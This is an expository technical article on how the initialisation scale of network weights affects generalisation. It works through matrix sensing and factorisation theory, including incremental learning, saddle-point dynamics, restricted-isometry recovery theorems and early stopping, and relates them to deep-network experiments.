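# Weight initialisation scale and generalisation: from matrix factorisation to deep networks

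## Initialisation scale and generalisation: the terms of the question

The initialisation scale of a neural network is the typical size of its random weights before training. Two training runs that differ only in this scale can both fit the same data perfectly but make different predictions on new data. Theorists understand the effect best in matrix factorisation, which is much simpler than training a deep network. There, training from tiny initial values recovers a simple solution that predicts well, while training from large values finds one that fits the data but predicts badly. It is harder to establish whether deep networks behave the same way.

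### Weights, training and test error

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, the weights, and then usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The commonest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps the other way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

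θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is cheaper and adds noise.

The rule needs starting values for the weights. They cannot all be exactly zero, because in a network with two or more layers and no additive constants, every gradient would then be zero and no weight would change. The usual choice is to draw each weight at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the spread of that distribution is the initialisation scale.

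Training error measures mistakes on the examples used for training, and test error measures mistakes on examples held back from it. A model generalises when its test error is low. Low training error does not guarantee this when the model is overparameterised, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the data. For example, infinitely many curves of degree ten pass through five given points, and most of them swing wildly in between. Large networks can fit even random data, as *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) notes, so low training error gives little information about which of the many fitting solutions training has reached. In practice, training often reaches one that generalises, even with no penalty in the loss to favour it. Researchers call this tendency implicit regularisation, and it depends partly on the initialisation scale.

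### Three ways to set the scale

The most direct way to vary the initialisation scale is to multiply all the starting weights by a factor α. An experimenter draws a random set of weights W, starts training from αW, and repeats the run from the same W with α = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, so that only the scale of the starting weights changes between runs.

Work on language models more often varies an exponent, the initialisation rate γ. Each weight in a layer with n inputs is drawn with standard deviation n^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) proposed γ as a setting that practitioners could tune. The usual default is γ = 0.5, which keeps signals from shrinking or growing as the network gets wider. Each unit sums n inputs, each multiplied by its own random weight. If the inputs are of size about one, the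 variance of the sum is n times the variance of a weight, so a standard deviation of n^(−1/2) keeps it at about one for any width. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) counts any rate above 0.5 as small initialisation.

A small change in the exponent γ can make a large difference to the weights. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) most closely compares γ = 0.5 with γ = 1. At width 2,048, these give standard deviations of about 0.022 and 0.0005, so going from the first to the second divides every weight by about 45. At width 128, the same change divides every weight by only about 11, so a given γ corresponds to a different α in networks of different width.

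The remaining method leaves the weights unchanged and multiplies the network's output by a constant c. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used such a factor to show that scale alone can change the character of training. If a network has L layers, no additive constants, and ReLU or linear units, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by exactly α^L, so halving the weights of a three-layer network reduces its output to an eighth. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, proved that such a network with multiplier c = α^L and learning rate η computes the same function at every training step as one with no multiplier, initial weights scaled by α, and learning rate ηα². Shrinking the weights at a fixed learning rate is therefore a different experiment from shrinking c at a fixed learning rate.

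A smaller scale therefore means a smaller α, a larger γ or a smaller c. These symbols are not standard. Chizat and colleagues multiply the output by α, while Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divide it by γ.

### The test case: recovering a matrix from a few measurements

Matrix sensing is the problem of recovering an unknown matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2019) studies the version relevant here, in which the unknown X* is a symmetric d×d matrix of low rank. Rank is the number of linearly independent columns. In a matrix of rank r, every column is a linear combination of the same r columns, so a low-rank matrix can be described with far fewer numbers than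 its d² entries. Each measurement multiplies the entries of a known matrix A_i by the matching entries of X* and adds up the products to give one number, y_i = ⟨A_i, X*⟩.

The model represents its guess as a product, UUᵀ, where U is a d×d matrix of adjustable weights and Uᵀ is its transpose. Gradient descent on U from the start U₀ = αB, where B is an orthonormal matrix (a rotation or reflection), reduces the squared loss

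f(U) = (1/2m) Σᵢ (y_i − ⟨A_i, UUᵀ⟩)²,

where m is the number of measurements. Because U is a full d×d matrix, nothing in the model forces the guess to have low rank.

In one simulation, Li and colleagues took d = 100, r = 5 and m = 2,500. A symmetric matrix of that size has 5,050 distinct entries, so 2,500 equations leave at least 2,550 directions in which the guess can change without affecting the measurements. But about 500 numbers are enough to specify a rank-5 matrix, so 2,500 measurements are plenty for anyone who knows to look for a low-rank answer.

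Some of the freedom is harmless, because replacing U by UR, for any rotation R, leaves UUᵀ unchanged. The problem is that other factors also have zero loss but give a different matrix as their product. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, point out that there are infinitely many of these. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, give a simple example from matrix completion, where the measurements are individual entries of the matrix. Filling the unobserved off-diagonal entries with zeros fits all the observed entries but recovers none of the missing ones.

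In a two-by-two example, let X* have rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so it has rank one. Suppose we measure the top-left entry, 1, and the off-diagonal entry, 2, but not the bottom-right entry, b. Any b ≥ 4 gives a matrix of the form UUᵀ that fits both measurements exactly, but only b = 4 gives rank one. Let u₁ and u₂ be the rows of U. At zero loss, u₁ has length 1 and its inner product with u₂ is 2, so b, the squared length of u₂, equals 4 + p², where p is the length of the component of u₂ perpendicular to u₁. The loss does not depend on p. If U starts at α times the identity matrix, p starts at α. Gradient descent with small steps reduces the training loss to zero from both α = 10 and α = 0.01, but b ends near 100 in the first case and within 0.001 of 4 in the second.

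The product form matters as well as the small initialisation. If gradient descent adjusted the entries of X directly, b would stay at its starting value, because the loss does not depend on b. With X = UUᵀ, the steps that fit the observed entries also change b.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern at full size. They measured test error as the distance between the recovered matrix and X*, relative to the size of X*. Starting from α = 1, the training error fell below 10⁻⁴ while the test error stayed around 10⁻¹, and the gap narrowed as they reduced α.

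Theorists care about this problem because it is already a small neural network. A two-layer network without its non-linear functions is a product of two matrices. This model is linear in its input but not in its weights, so training it poses some of the same difficulties as training a real network. A network with quadratic units also reduces to this problem. It computes Uᵀx and adds up the squares of the results, which gives the output ⟨xxᵀ, UUᵀ⟩, so each training example x acts as a measurement with A = xxᵀ. Matrix factorisation also has a practical advantage over image or text data, because the experimenter chose X* and can measure the error exactly. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes it as a common testbed for theories of generalisation.

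Matrix factorisation lacks many features of deep network training. A linear network can only represent linear functions, however many layers it has. The matrix problem has a true low-rank solution, but nobody knows in advance what a simple solution to an image-recognition task would look like, or whether one exists. The squared loss differs from the losses classifiers normally use. Most of the theorems concern plain gradient descent, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) still listed the behaviour of SGD in fully connected linear networks trained from a small scale as an open problem.

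### Lazy and rich training

In the lazy regime, the weights move so little during training that the network's internal features barely change from their random initial state, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. A large initialisation scale typically produces this regime.

In the rich regime, training changes the features substantially, so they come to reflect the task's structure. A small initialisation scale typically produces this regime, and at very small scales the network often learns some components of the task well before others.

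### Is smaller always better?

The research centres on three questions. Does a small initialisation scale help generalisation in matrix problems, and under what conditions? Does the benefit carry over to deep networks trained with SGD? And does the benefit continue as the scale shrinks, or does generalisation get worse below some point?

The results for matrices are largely theorems. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi proved that, with suitable measurements, shrinking α makes the test error arbitrarily small, while the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The evidence for networks is mostly experimental. In 2018 Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a three-unit network, and test performance got worse as they raised the variance of the starting weights. This experiment did not establish how small the scale should be. Yeom and colleagues have since found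 that reducing it helps only up to a point. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one of their networks reached 53.57% test accuracy at the default multiplier c = 1 and 59.76% at c = 1/16, but accuracy fell again at smaller values of c.

A peak like this is easy to confuse with a more familiar one. Test error can be non-monotonic over training time. Within a single run at a fixed scale, it falls for a while and then rises as the model starts to fit chance features of the training data. The standard remedy is early stopping, which ends training before the training loss has converged. Test error can also be non-monotonic in scale, meaning that among runs started from different scales, the best result comes from a scale in the middle of the range. Neither pattern implies the other. Test error might fall steadily to the end of every run while the middle scale still gives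 the lowest error, or it might rise late in every run while the smallest scale gives the lowest error throughout.

Networks that start from a smaller scale usually take longer to train, so if every run gets the same number of steps, the smallest scales may look bad only because those runs are unfinished. In 2024, Atanasov and colleagues trained networks on fresh data at every step and found that the non-monotonic pattern in scale seen in short runs disappeared with longer training.

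Neither unfinished training nor overfitting late in the run explains the peak that Yeom and colleagues found. They reused a fixed training set, as the matrix experiments do, and compared only settings at which the networks got more than 99% of the training examples right. Late overfitting could not lower a run's score, because they used its best test accuracy at any point in training. In a further check, they trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) on synthetic pictures and stopped each run at its lowest loss on held-out data, and the best output multiplier stayed the same.

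## How gradient descent from small weights builds a low-rank matrix

The mechanism is easiest to follow when the whole target matrix X* is known and the loss compares UUᵀ with X* entry by entry. Every run then ends at X*, whatever the initialisation scale. The scale only changes the order in which parts of the matrix appear during training. That order affects the final result when some entries of X* are hidden.

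### One growth equation for each component

Let the loss be a quarter of the sum of squared differences between the entries of X* and UUᵀ. With very small steps, gradient descent closely follows the differential equation

dU/dt = (X* − UUᵀ)U,

which theorists call gradient flow. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

A symmetric matrix is a sum of components, each with a direction (an eigenvector) and a strength (an eigenvalue). Its rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. If U starts at α times the identity matrix, UUᵀ starts with the same small strength, α², in every direction. Under gradient flow, UUᵀ has the same eigenvectors as X*, and each component changes independently of the others.

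Take a component whose eigenvalue in X* is λ, and let s be its current eigenvalue in UUᵀ. In that direction U has size u = √s, and the flow gives du/dt = (λ − u²)u. Since s = u²,

ds/dt = 2s(λ − s), with s₀ = α² at the start.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for a two-layer linear network. It is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth, and its solution is

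s(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/s₀ − 1)e^(−2λt)).

While s is tiny it grows exponentially, roughly as α²e^(2λt), and it levels off as it approaches λ. It reaches half its final value at

t = ln(λ/s₀ − 1) / (2λ).

A component with twice the eigenvalue therefore rises in about half the time. Gradient descent with a finite step size η behaves in much the same way. Jiang, Chen and Ding (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Regularization in Model-free Overparametrized Asymmetric Matrix Factorization* that each step multiplies u by 1 + η(λ − u²). While a component is small, it grows roughly exponentially, and components with larger eigenvalues grow faster.

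### A worked example

Suppose X* has eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Call UUᵀ "nearly rank 2" while its two stronger components are above 90% of their targets and the weakest is below 10% of its own. The logistic solution gives these times:

| α | Half-rise, λ = 1 | Half-rise, λ = 0.5 | Half-rise, λ = 0.1 | Nearly rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 57.6 | from 15.3 to 46.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 34.5 | from 10.7 to 23.5 |
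| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 11.0 | never |

Starting from α = 0.001, the two largest eigenvalues at t = 30 are almost exactly 1 and 0.5, and the smallest is 0.0004. Starting from α = 0.1, the weakest component has reached 27% of its target by the time the second reaches 90%.

The interval shrinks because α affects the delay before a component rises but not how long the rise takes. From any sufficiently small start, a component takes about 2.2/λ to climb from 10% to 90% of its target. The delay is roughly ln(1/α)/λ, so the time between two components' rises grows without limit as α shrinks. Gradient descent therefore fits the components one after another, strongest first, which is called incremental learning.

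At α = 1 there is no such order. The first component starts at its target and stays there, while the other two start above their targets and have to shrink, so the half-rise formula gives no value for any of the three. When the second has fallen to within 10% of 0.5, at t = 1.7, the weakest is still at 0.28, nearly three times its correct value. The run never passes through a good rank-1 or rank-2 approximation of X*.

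Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, derived the limit as α goes to zero. The waiting times become infinite in this limit, so they divided time by a quantity equivalent to ln(1/α). In rescaled time, each component switches on abruptly at 1/λ, and between the k-th switch and the next, the network computes the best solution of rank k. In the example, the switches would come at 1, 2 and 10. At α = 0.001 the rescaled half-rise times are 1.0, 1.9 and 8.3, so even at this small α the weakest component rises noticeably earlier than in the limit.

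How small α must be depends on the relative gap between eigenvalues, δ = (λ_r − λ_{r+1})/λ_r. Jiang and colleagues proved that gradient descent passes within a relative error ε of the best rank-r approximation if α is below about ε^(1/δ), ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the gap therefore squares the required scale, for example from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. Their theorem covers rectangular matrices and random starts, where the components do interact. In their experiments, the error followed the predicted power of α down to about 10⁻¹⁵, where they suspect rounding error became dominant.

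### From one saddle point to the next

Incremental learning also shows in the loss. In the example, the loss starts near 0.315 and drops to about 0.065 once the first component has risen, to 0.0025 after the second, and to zero after the third. When α is small, the loss curve has a long plateau before each drop.

Each flat step corresponds to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. U = 0 is a saddle point, and so is any U that fits the k strongest components exactly and has nothing in the others, because a component of size zero does not grow. A run from small α comes close to such a point without reaching it exactly, and stays nearby until the next component has grown from almost nothing.

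Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Linear Networks Dynamics*, called this the saddle-to-saddle regime and studied it in linear networks of any depth with random initial weights. They proved that as α goes to zero, the path leaves the origin and arrives at a saddle point of rank one. They conjectured that the path then continues through saddles of rank two, three and so on, and supported this with simulations.

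### Why the product form matters

Suppose gradient descent adjusted the entries of a matrix X directly to match a target X*, with half the sum of squared differences as the loss. The gradient flow would be dX/dt = X* − X. Starting from zero, a component with target value λ would follow s = λ(1 − e^(−t)), so all components would reach half their targets at t = 0.69. At any t > 0, X would be a scaled-down copy of X*, so stopping early would shrink the solution without reducing its rank.

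When the matrix is parameterised as UUᵀ, the gradient for one factor contains the other factor as a multiplier. Each component therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current size s. Components with larger eigenvalues grow faster at first, and their larger size then makes them grow faster still. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as a momentum-like effect.

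Gidel and colleagues trained a one-layer and a two-layer linear model to reproduce synthetic 20-dimensional data, generated from five underlying factors plus slight noise. Only the two-layer model learned in distinct steps, one component per step.

The product form produces this order only if both factors start small. Suppose a component is a product ab, with a in one layer and b in the other. Saxe and colleagues showed that da/dt = b(λ − ab) and db/dt = a(λ − ab), so the product grows at the rate (a² + b²)(λ − ab). If a and b both start at 0.001, the multiplier a² + b² is tiny and the component grows slowly at first. If a starts at 1 and b at 0.000001, the initial product is the same, but the multiplier is about 1 from the start. The components with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1 then reach half their targets between about t = 0.6 and t = 0.7, nearly as if there were no second factor.

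Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, exactly solved the training dynamics of two-layer linear networks for a family of starts in which the layers have unequal scales. They found that whether training is lazy or rich depends on the relative scale of the layers as well as the absolute scale. A small output at the start is therefore weak evidence that a network will learn incrementally.

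### More factors, sharper separation

Suppose the matrix is a product of N factors instead of two, all starting at the same scale α, so that each component of the product starts at s₀ = αᴺ. Saxe and colleagues found that the growth equation becomes

ds/dt = N s^(2−2/N) (λ − s).

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* extended the law to other losses, including those for partly observed matrices, provided that neighbouring factors start balanced. The general law replaces λ − s with the projection of the negative loss gradient onto the component.

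For N = 2 the power of s is 1, which gives exponential growth. For N = 3 the power is 4/3, and it approaches 2 as N increases. When the power is above 1, the percentage growth rate increases with size, so a tiny component barely grows at first, then accelerates sharply as it gets larger.

Adding a third factor keeps the components near zero for much longer. If components with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 both start at s₀ = 10⁻⁶, then with two factors they reach half their final values at t = 6.9 and 13.1. By the time the first does so, the second has grown a thousandfold, to about 0.001. With three factors, they reach half their final values at about t = 99 and t = 198, and at the earlier time the second is still at about 0.000008, only eight times its starting value. The first component takes about two units of time to climb from 10% to 90% of its final value in both cases, so almost all of the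 extra time passes before that climb begins.

In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) proved how small the initial value s₀ must be for components to be learned incrementally. They call the learning of two components incremental if, at some moment, the stronger has passed a set fraction of its target while the weaker is still below another, much lower fraction of its own. Let r be the ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller. With two factors, the largest s₀ that allows incremental learning shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) as the eigenvalues get closer together. With three or more factors, it shrinks only as a power of r − 1.

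When eigenvalues are close, three factors can learn the components one after another from a much larger s₀ than two factors can. For r = 1.1, solving the growth equations shows that the stronger component reaches 90% before the weaker reaches 10% only if s₀ is below about 3 × 10⁻²¹ with two factors, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵ with three. Nobody trains from an s₀ as small as 3 × 10⁻²¹, so with two factors similar components will in practice rise together.

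Adding factors delays the growth of each component. With two factors the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/α, and with three it grows in proportion to 1/α itself. In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) also found, in simulations of ordinary gradient descent with the starting product held fixed, that adding factors made each component start later and then rise more steeply.

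### Starts that do not line up with the target

The derivation so far assumes U₀ = αI, which keeps the components from mixing, but real initial weights are random and do not share the eigenvectors of X*. Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for aligned initial weights, then compared the solution with simulations that started from small random weights. The formula predicted the learning curves of both a linear network and one with a non-linear (tanh) hidden layer reasonably well, though they warned that the agreement for the tanh network probably depends on the task.

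Chou and colleagues proved that an aligned start can also lead gradient descent to the wrong matrix. If every factor starts at the same small multiple of the identity, gradient descent recovers only the non-negative eigenvalues of a symmetric target and sets the negative ones to zero. Starting one factor slightly smaller than the rest lets it recover the negative eigenvalues too.

For the two-factor symmetric case, Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, dropped the alignment assumption. The matrix S = UUᵀ obeys

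dS/dt = X*S + SX* − 2S².

This is a matrix Riccati equation, a type that control theorists solved decades ago. It looks hard because of the squared term, but the inverse P = S⁻¹ obeys dP/dt = 2I − X*P − PX*, which is linear. Solving that and inverting back gives, for any invertible start S₀,

S(t) = e^(X*t) (S₀⁻¹ + G(t))⁻¹ e^(X*t), where G(t) = 2∫₀ᵗ e^(2X*τ) dτ.

If S and X* are single numbers, this reduces to the logistic curve. In general, the initial misalignment with X* enters only through S₀⁻¹, and G(t) grows exponentially, fastest in the strongest directions of X*. S therefore fits X* one direction at a time.

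From this formula Min and Vidal derived explicit time windows. If the non-zero eigenvalues of X* are distinct and α is small enough, S(t) stays within a tolerance ε of the best rank-k approximation for all t between

ln(C/α²)/(2λ_k) and ln(c/α²)/(2λ_{k+1}).

The constants c and C depend on ε, the largest eigenvalue of X* and the shape of the initialisation. (Min and Vidal's α multiplies UUᵀ, so it equals our α².) For the example above, with an aligned initialisation, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the rank-2 window runs from t = 16.8 to t = 54.1. A badly conditioned initialisation, much weaker in some directions than in others, makes the constants worse and requires a smaller α.

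Earlier results covered parts of this. Saxe, Gidel, Gissin and their colleagues derived exact or nearly exact learning curves, but only for starts aligned with the target. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* allowed much more general starts and losses, but gave only the rates at which components move, not their full paths. Jacot and colleagues treated random starts at any depth, but proved only the first step of the sequence. Min and Vidal prove the whole sequence and give the times of its steps, but for a narrower problem: two factors that are transposes of each other, a fully observed target, continuous time, and a U with at least as many columns as rows. Extending their result to a random start would require an additional bound on how badly conditioned S₀ can be, and they left general rectangular factors to future work.

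### When the data leave part of the matrix open

With partial measurements, the flow is still dU/dt = MU, but M is now a sum of the measurement matrices A_i, weighted by the current measurement errors, instead of X* − UUᵀ. Components still grow in proportion to their current size, but M becomes zero as soon as UUᵀ fits the measurements, so all components stop growing, including those that are still small.

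This favours a low-rank matrix when the weights start small. If the first few components are enough to fit the data, training ends before the others have grown. In the earlier two-by-two example, the single component that fits the measured entries 1 and 2 also gives the missing entry, 4. The argument requires M to point towards the components of X* early in training, which happens only with enough measurements of a suitable kind. The finite-sample theorems address this condition.

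A large initialisation can leave large errors in entries that the data don't constrain. Let X* be a three-by-three matrix with 1, 0.5 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and suppose the data cover only the top-left two-by-two block. No measurement involves the third row of U, so its gradient is always zero and it never changes. The bottom-right entry of UUᵀ, which should be 0, therefore stays at α² however long training runs. This is 0.000001 for α = 0.001 but 1 for α = 1, although both runs reach zero training loss. If the data covered the whole matrix, the same entry would decay as α²/(1 + 2α²t), falling from 1 to about 0.01 by t = 50 when α = 1.

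Where the data don't determine an entry, the starting weights in effect do, and a small α makes it close to zero. That is correct here because the hidden entry is zero. If it were 0.1, starting small would give an error of about 0.1, and no choice of α could reveal the true value.

Experiments on matrix completion show the same dependence on scale. Jacot and colleagues trained a four-layer linear network on some of the entries of a ten-by-ten matrix of rank 3. They started each run from the same random weights, multiplied by one of three values of α. With the largest α, the network fitted the observed entries but missed the low-rank structure. With smaller values, plateaus appeared in the loss and the network predicted the hidden entries.

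*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* tested depth and scale together on 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, with initial weights of standard deviation 0.001. Products of three and four factors recovered the matrix much more accurately than products of two when few entries were visible, and all depths did well when many were. Reducing the standard deviation to a half and then a quarter of its original value pushed the two-factor solutions towards lower rank but had no observable effect on the deeper ones. The growth equations suggest that this is because the deeper products already separate their components well at that scale, while separation in a two-factor product improves only logarithmically as α shrinks.

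## Recovery guarantees for small initialisation and when early stopping is needed

With partial measurements, gradient descent from small weights recovers X* only if the matrix M, which controls how fast each component grows, is close to X* − UUᵀ. The main theorems ensure this by assuming that the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property (RIP).

### The restricted isometry property

Measurement matrices A₁, …, A_m satisfy RIP of rank q with constant δ, where δ lies between 0 and 1, if every matrix X of rank at most q obeys

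(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖².

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. RIP means that the average squared measurement of a low-rank matrix X is within a fraction δ of ‖X‖². If the entries of each Aᵢ are independent normal random numbers, RIP holds with high probability once m exceeds a constant times dq/δ².

The restriction to low rank is necessary because, when there are fewer measurements than distinct entries, some non-zero matrices give zero on every measurement and so violate the left-hand inequality. RIP implies that all such matrices have high rank.

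If RIP holds at rank 2r, X* is the only matrix of rank r or less that fits noiseless data. The difference between two such matrices would have rank at most 2r and all its measurements would be zero, so by RIP the difference itself must be zero. Matrices of higher rank can still fit the data, and a square U can represent many of them, so RIP does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a low-rank matrix.

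Observing single entries, as in matrix completion, violates RIP because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved has rank one, yet all its measurements are zero. The theorems in this section therefore do not cover matrix completion, even though small initialisation often works there.

### The first finite-sample theorem

Li and colleagues scale X* so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, and write κ for the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest non-zero one. For the orthonormal start U₀ = αB they make three assumptions, in which c is a small constant:

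- RIP holds at rank 4r with δ ≤ c/(κ³√r log² d).
- The scale α is at most c times the smaller of 1/d and δ√r κ.
- The learning rate η is at most cδ.

Then, up to a constant factor,

‖U_T U_Tᵀ − X*‖² ≤ α√d/κ²

for every step T between about κ log(d/α)/η and 1/(η√(dκα)). The left-hand side is a test error, because it equals the expected squared error on a fresh normal measurement. For κ of moderate size, on the order of dr² log³ d measurements are enough.

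Reducing α lowers the error bound and lengthens the interval over which it holds. For d = 100 and κ = 1, ignoring the constants, the squared error at α = 10⁻⁶ is at most 10⁻⁵ between about 18/η and 100/η steps. At α = 10⁻¹⁰, it is at most 10⁻⁹ between about 28/η and 10,000/η steps.

### Why the error depends on α

With a factor of two absorbed into η, each step of gradient descent is

U_{t+1} = (I + ηM_t)U_t, where M_t = (1/m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨Aᵢ, U_tU_tᵀ⟩)Aᵢ.

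Under RIP, M_t acts much like X* − U_tU_tᵀ as long as that difference is nearly low-rank. The proof is delicate because RIP applies only while U_tU_tᵀ stays nearly low-rank, which itself depends on RIP. Small deviations from low rank can accumulate with every step, so Li and colleagues also have to show that the fit is complete before these deviations become too large.

The rank-one case shows the competition between growth rates. Split U_t into a signal part, which lies along the single direction of X*, and an error part E_t, which contains everything else. Let a_t be the size of the signal. If δ is at most 0.01, the signal grows by a factor of at least 1 + η/3 per step until it reaches 1/2, while the error obeys

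‖E_{t+1}‖ ≤ (1 + 2ηδ)‖E_t‖ + 2ηδa_t.

Suppose δ = 0.01 and both parts start at 10⁻⁶. By the time the signal reaches 1/2, repeated multiplication by 1 + 2ηδ has increased the error by a factor of only about 2.2.

The last term, 2ηδa_t, is error that the signal introduces, and it does not shrink with α. This simple argument therefore gives a final error of about δ log(1/δ), however small the initial weights are.

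To remove the leak, Li and colleagues let the signal subspace move. They start with the column space of X* and, at each step, multiply it by I + ηM_t, the same matrix they apply to U. Whatever leaks out of the old subspace then lies inside the new one and counts as signal. They prove that the subspace tilts only slightly. Each step now changes the error part only by multiplication, so it stays proportional to its starting size and is still at most 4α when the signal has grown.

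The signal has rank at most r by construction, so RIP applies to it and it converges to X*. The remaining degrees of freedom in the d² weights are all in E_t, which starts at size α in every direction and hardly grows. The final error therefore depends on α rather than the number of weights, except for a factor of √d that a smaller α can offset.

Once UUᵀ fits the data, M_t is close to zero and E_t grows even more slowly. The interval ends where the proof can no longer bound that growth.

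The argument extends to networks with quadratic units if the algorithm is modified. The measurement matrices xxᵀ in these networks violate RIP, because for normal inputs their weighted sum behaves like 2X plus a multiple of the identity, while the proof requires it to behave like X. Li and colleagues discard unusually large outputs and rescale U at each step to cancel the identity term, which requires knowing the overall size of the true weights. With these changes, they prove a generalisation error of order dκα from roughly dr⁵κ⁶ examples.

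### Simulations with gradient descent and SGD

The theorem's conditions are far stricter than the simulations suggest is necessary. For d = 100 and r = 5, the expression dr² log³ d is about 240,000, while the matrix has only 5,050 distinct entries. Li and colleagues used 5dr = 2,500 measurements. They started from α times the identity, took 10,000 steps of size 0.0025, and repeated each run with three fresh sets of measurements. With α = 1, these runs fit the data closely but had a large test error.

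SGD also generalised poorly from a large initialisation. In a separate run from the identity matrix, each step used one randomly chosen measurement and a step size of 8 × 10⁻⁵. The training error fell to 10⁻⁷ but the test error remained large, as it did with full gradient descent from the same start. The theorem covers SGD only if every batch satisfies RIP by itself, which a single measurement cannot do. The noise largely averages out with such small steps, so this run does not show whether noisier SGD would generalise better.

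In another simulation, with a rank-one target, Li and colleagues dropped the product form. They updated the entries of X directly and, after each step, projected X back to the matrices without negative eigenvalues. Gradient descent on U recovered X* accurately across the whole range they tested, from 5d to 35d measurements. The direct method did much worse, and worse still when they raised d from 100 to 150.

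### Three phases from a random start

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi drew the initial weights from a normal distribution instead of using an orthonormal start. They allowed U to have any number of columns k ≥ r and found that training passes through three phases.

The first is alignment. While U is tiny, UUᵀ contributes almost nothing to the measurement errors, so M stays close to its initial value M₀ = (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢAᵢ. After t steps, U is therefore about (I + ηM₀)ᵗU₀. Multiplying repeatedly by a fixed matrix is the power method, a standard way to compute leading eigenvectors. RIP makes M₀ resemble X*, so the leading r directions of U turn towards those of X*. Older algorithms computed these eigenvectors explicitly and started from them (spectral initialisation), but a small random start makes that extra computation unnecessary.

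At the end of this phase, U points in the right directions but is still close to the saddle point at zero. In the saddle-avoidance phase, the r signal components grow geometrically until the weakest one in UUᵀ reaches about a tenth of λ_r, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of X*. The test error begins to fall. In the refinement phase, UUᵀ converges geometrically towards X* until the error reaches a floor that depends on α. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi prove that, with the largest eigenvalue of X* scaled to 1, this floor is at most α^(21/16) times a factor that depends on d, k, κ and r.

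The number of steps is at most a constant times 1/(ηλ_r) times the sum of three logarithms, one for each phase. The alignment term does not contain α. The other two grow as ln(1/α) because the signal grows and the remaining error shrinks geometrically, so each further factor of ten takes the same number of steps. Dividing α by ten adds about 4.6 to the sum and divides the error bound by about 20.

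This improves on the theorem of Li and colleagues in two ways. They bound the squared error, so their bound on the error itself falls only as √α. The full version of their theorem also requires δ to shrink with α, so smaller initial weights would need more measurements. By contrast, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi keep δ fixed as α goes to zero.

The condition on α is severe, however. For k ≥ d it includes the factor (2κ)^(−6κ), which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ at κ = 2 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at κ = 4. This factor disappears if the initialisation is orthonormal, so it comes from the analysis of how a random initialisation aligns. The number of measurements must still grow as r², as in every theorem of this kind at the time, although numerical evidence suggested that growth as r was enough.

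In their experiments, a much larger α was enough. They used d = 200, r = 5, 10,000 measurements and a step size of 1/4. To see the effect of α, they gave U 180 columns and stopped every run at the same small training loss, so unfinished training cannot explain the differences. The test error fell roughly as a power of α. In another experiment, increasing the number of columns from 5 to 10 reduced the number of steps needed to reach a squared error of 10⁻⁴, and adding more columns made little difference. All five non-zero eigenvalues of the target were equal, which is the easiest case for the theory.

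### Early stopping without noise

Both theorems guarantee a small error at a particular step or over an interval of steps. Neither rules out the error rising later, so the guarantees apply only if training stops in time.

In practice the test error did not rise. Li and colleagues continued a run from α = 0.01 for 100,000 steps, and the test error was still falling at the end. With its constants set to one, the theorem guarantees nothing for this run, because the interval it covers would end before it began. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi ran 400,000 steps. From α = 10⁻³, training and test error both fell quickly and then slowly. From α = 0.5, the training error fell to machine precision while the test error barely changed. Stopping early would not have helped that run, because its test error never reached a low point and then rose.

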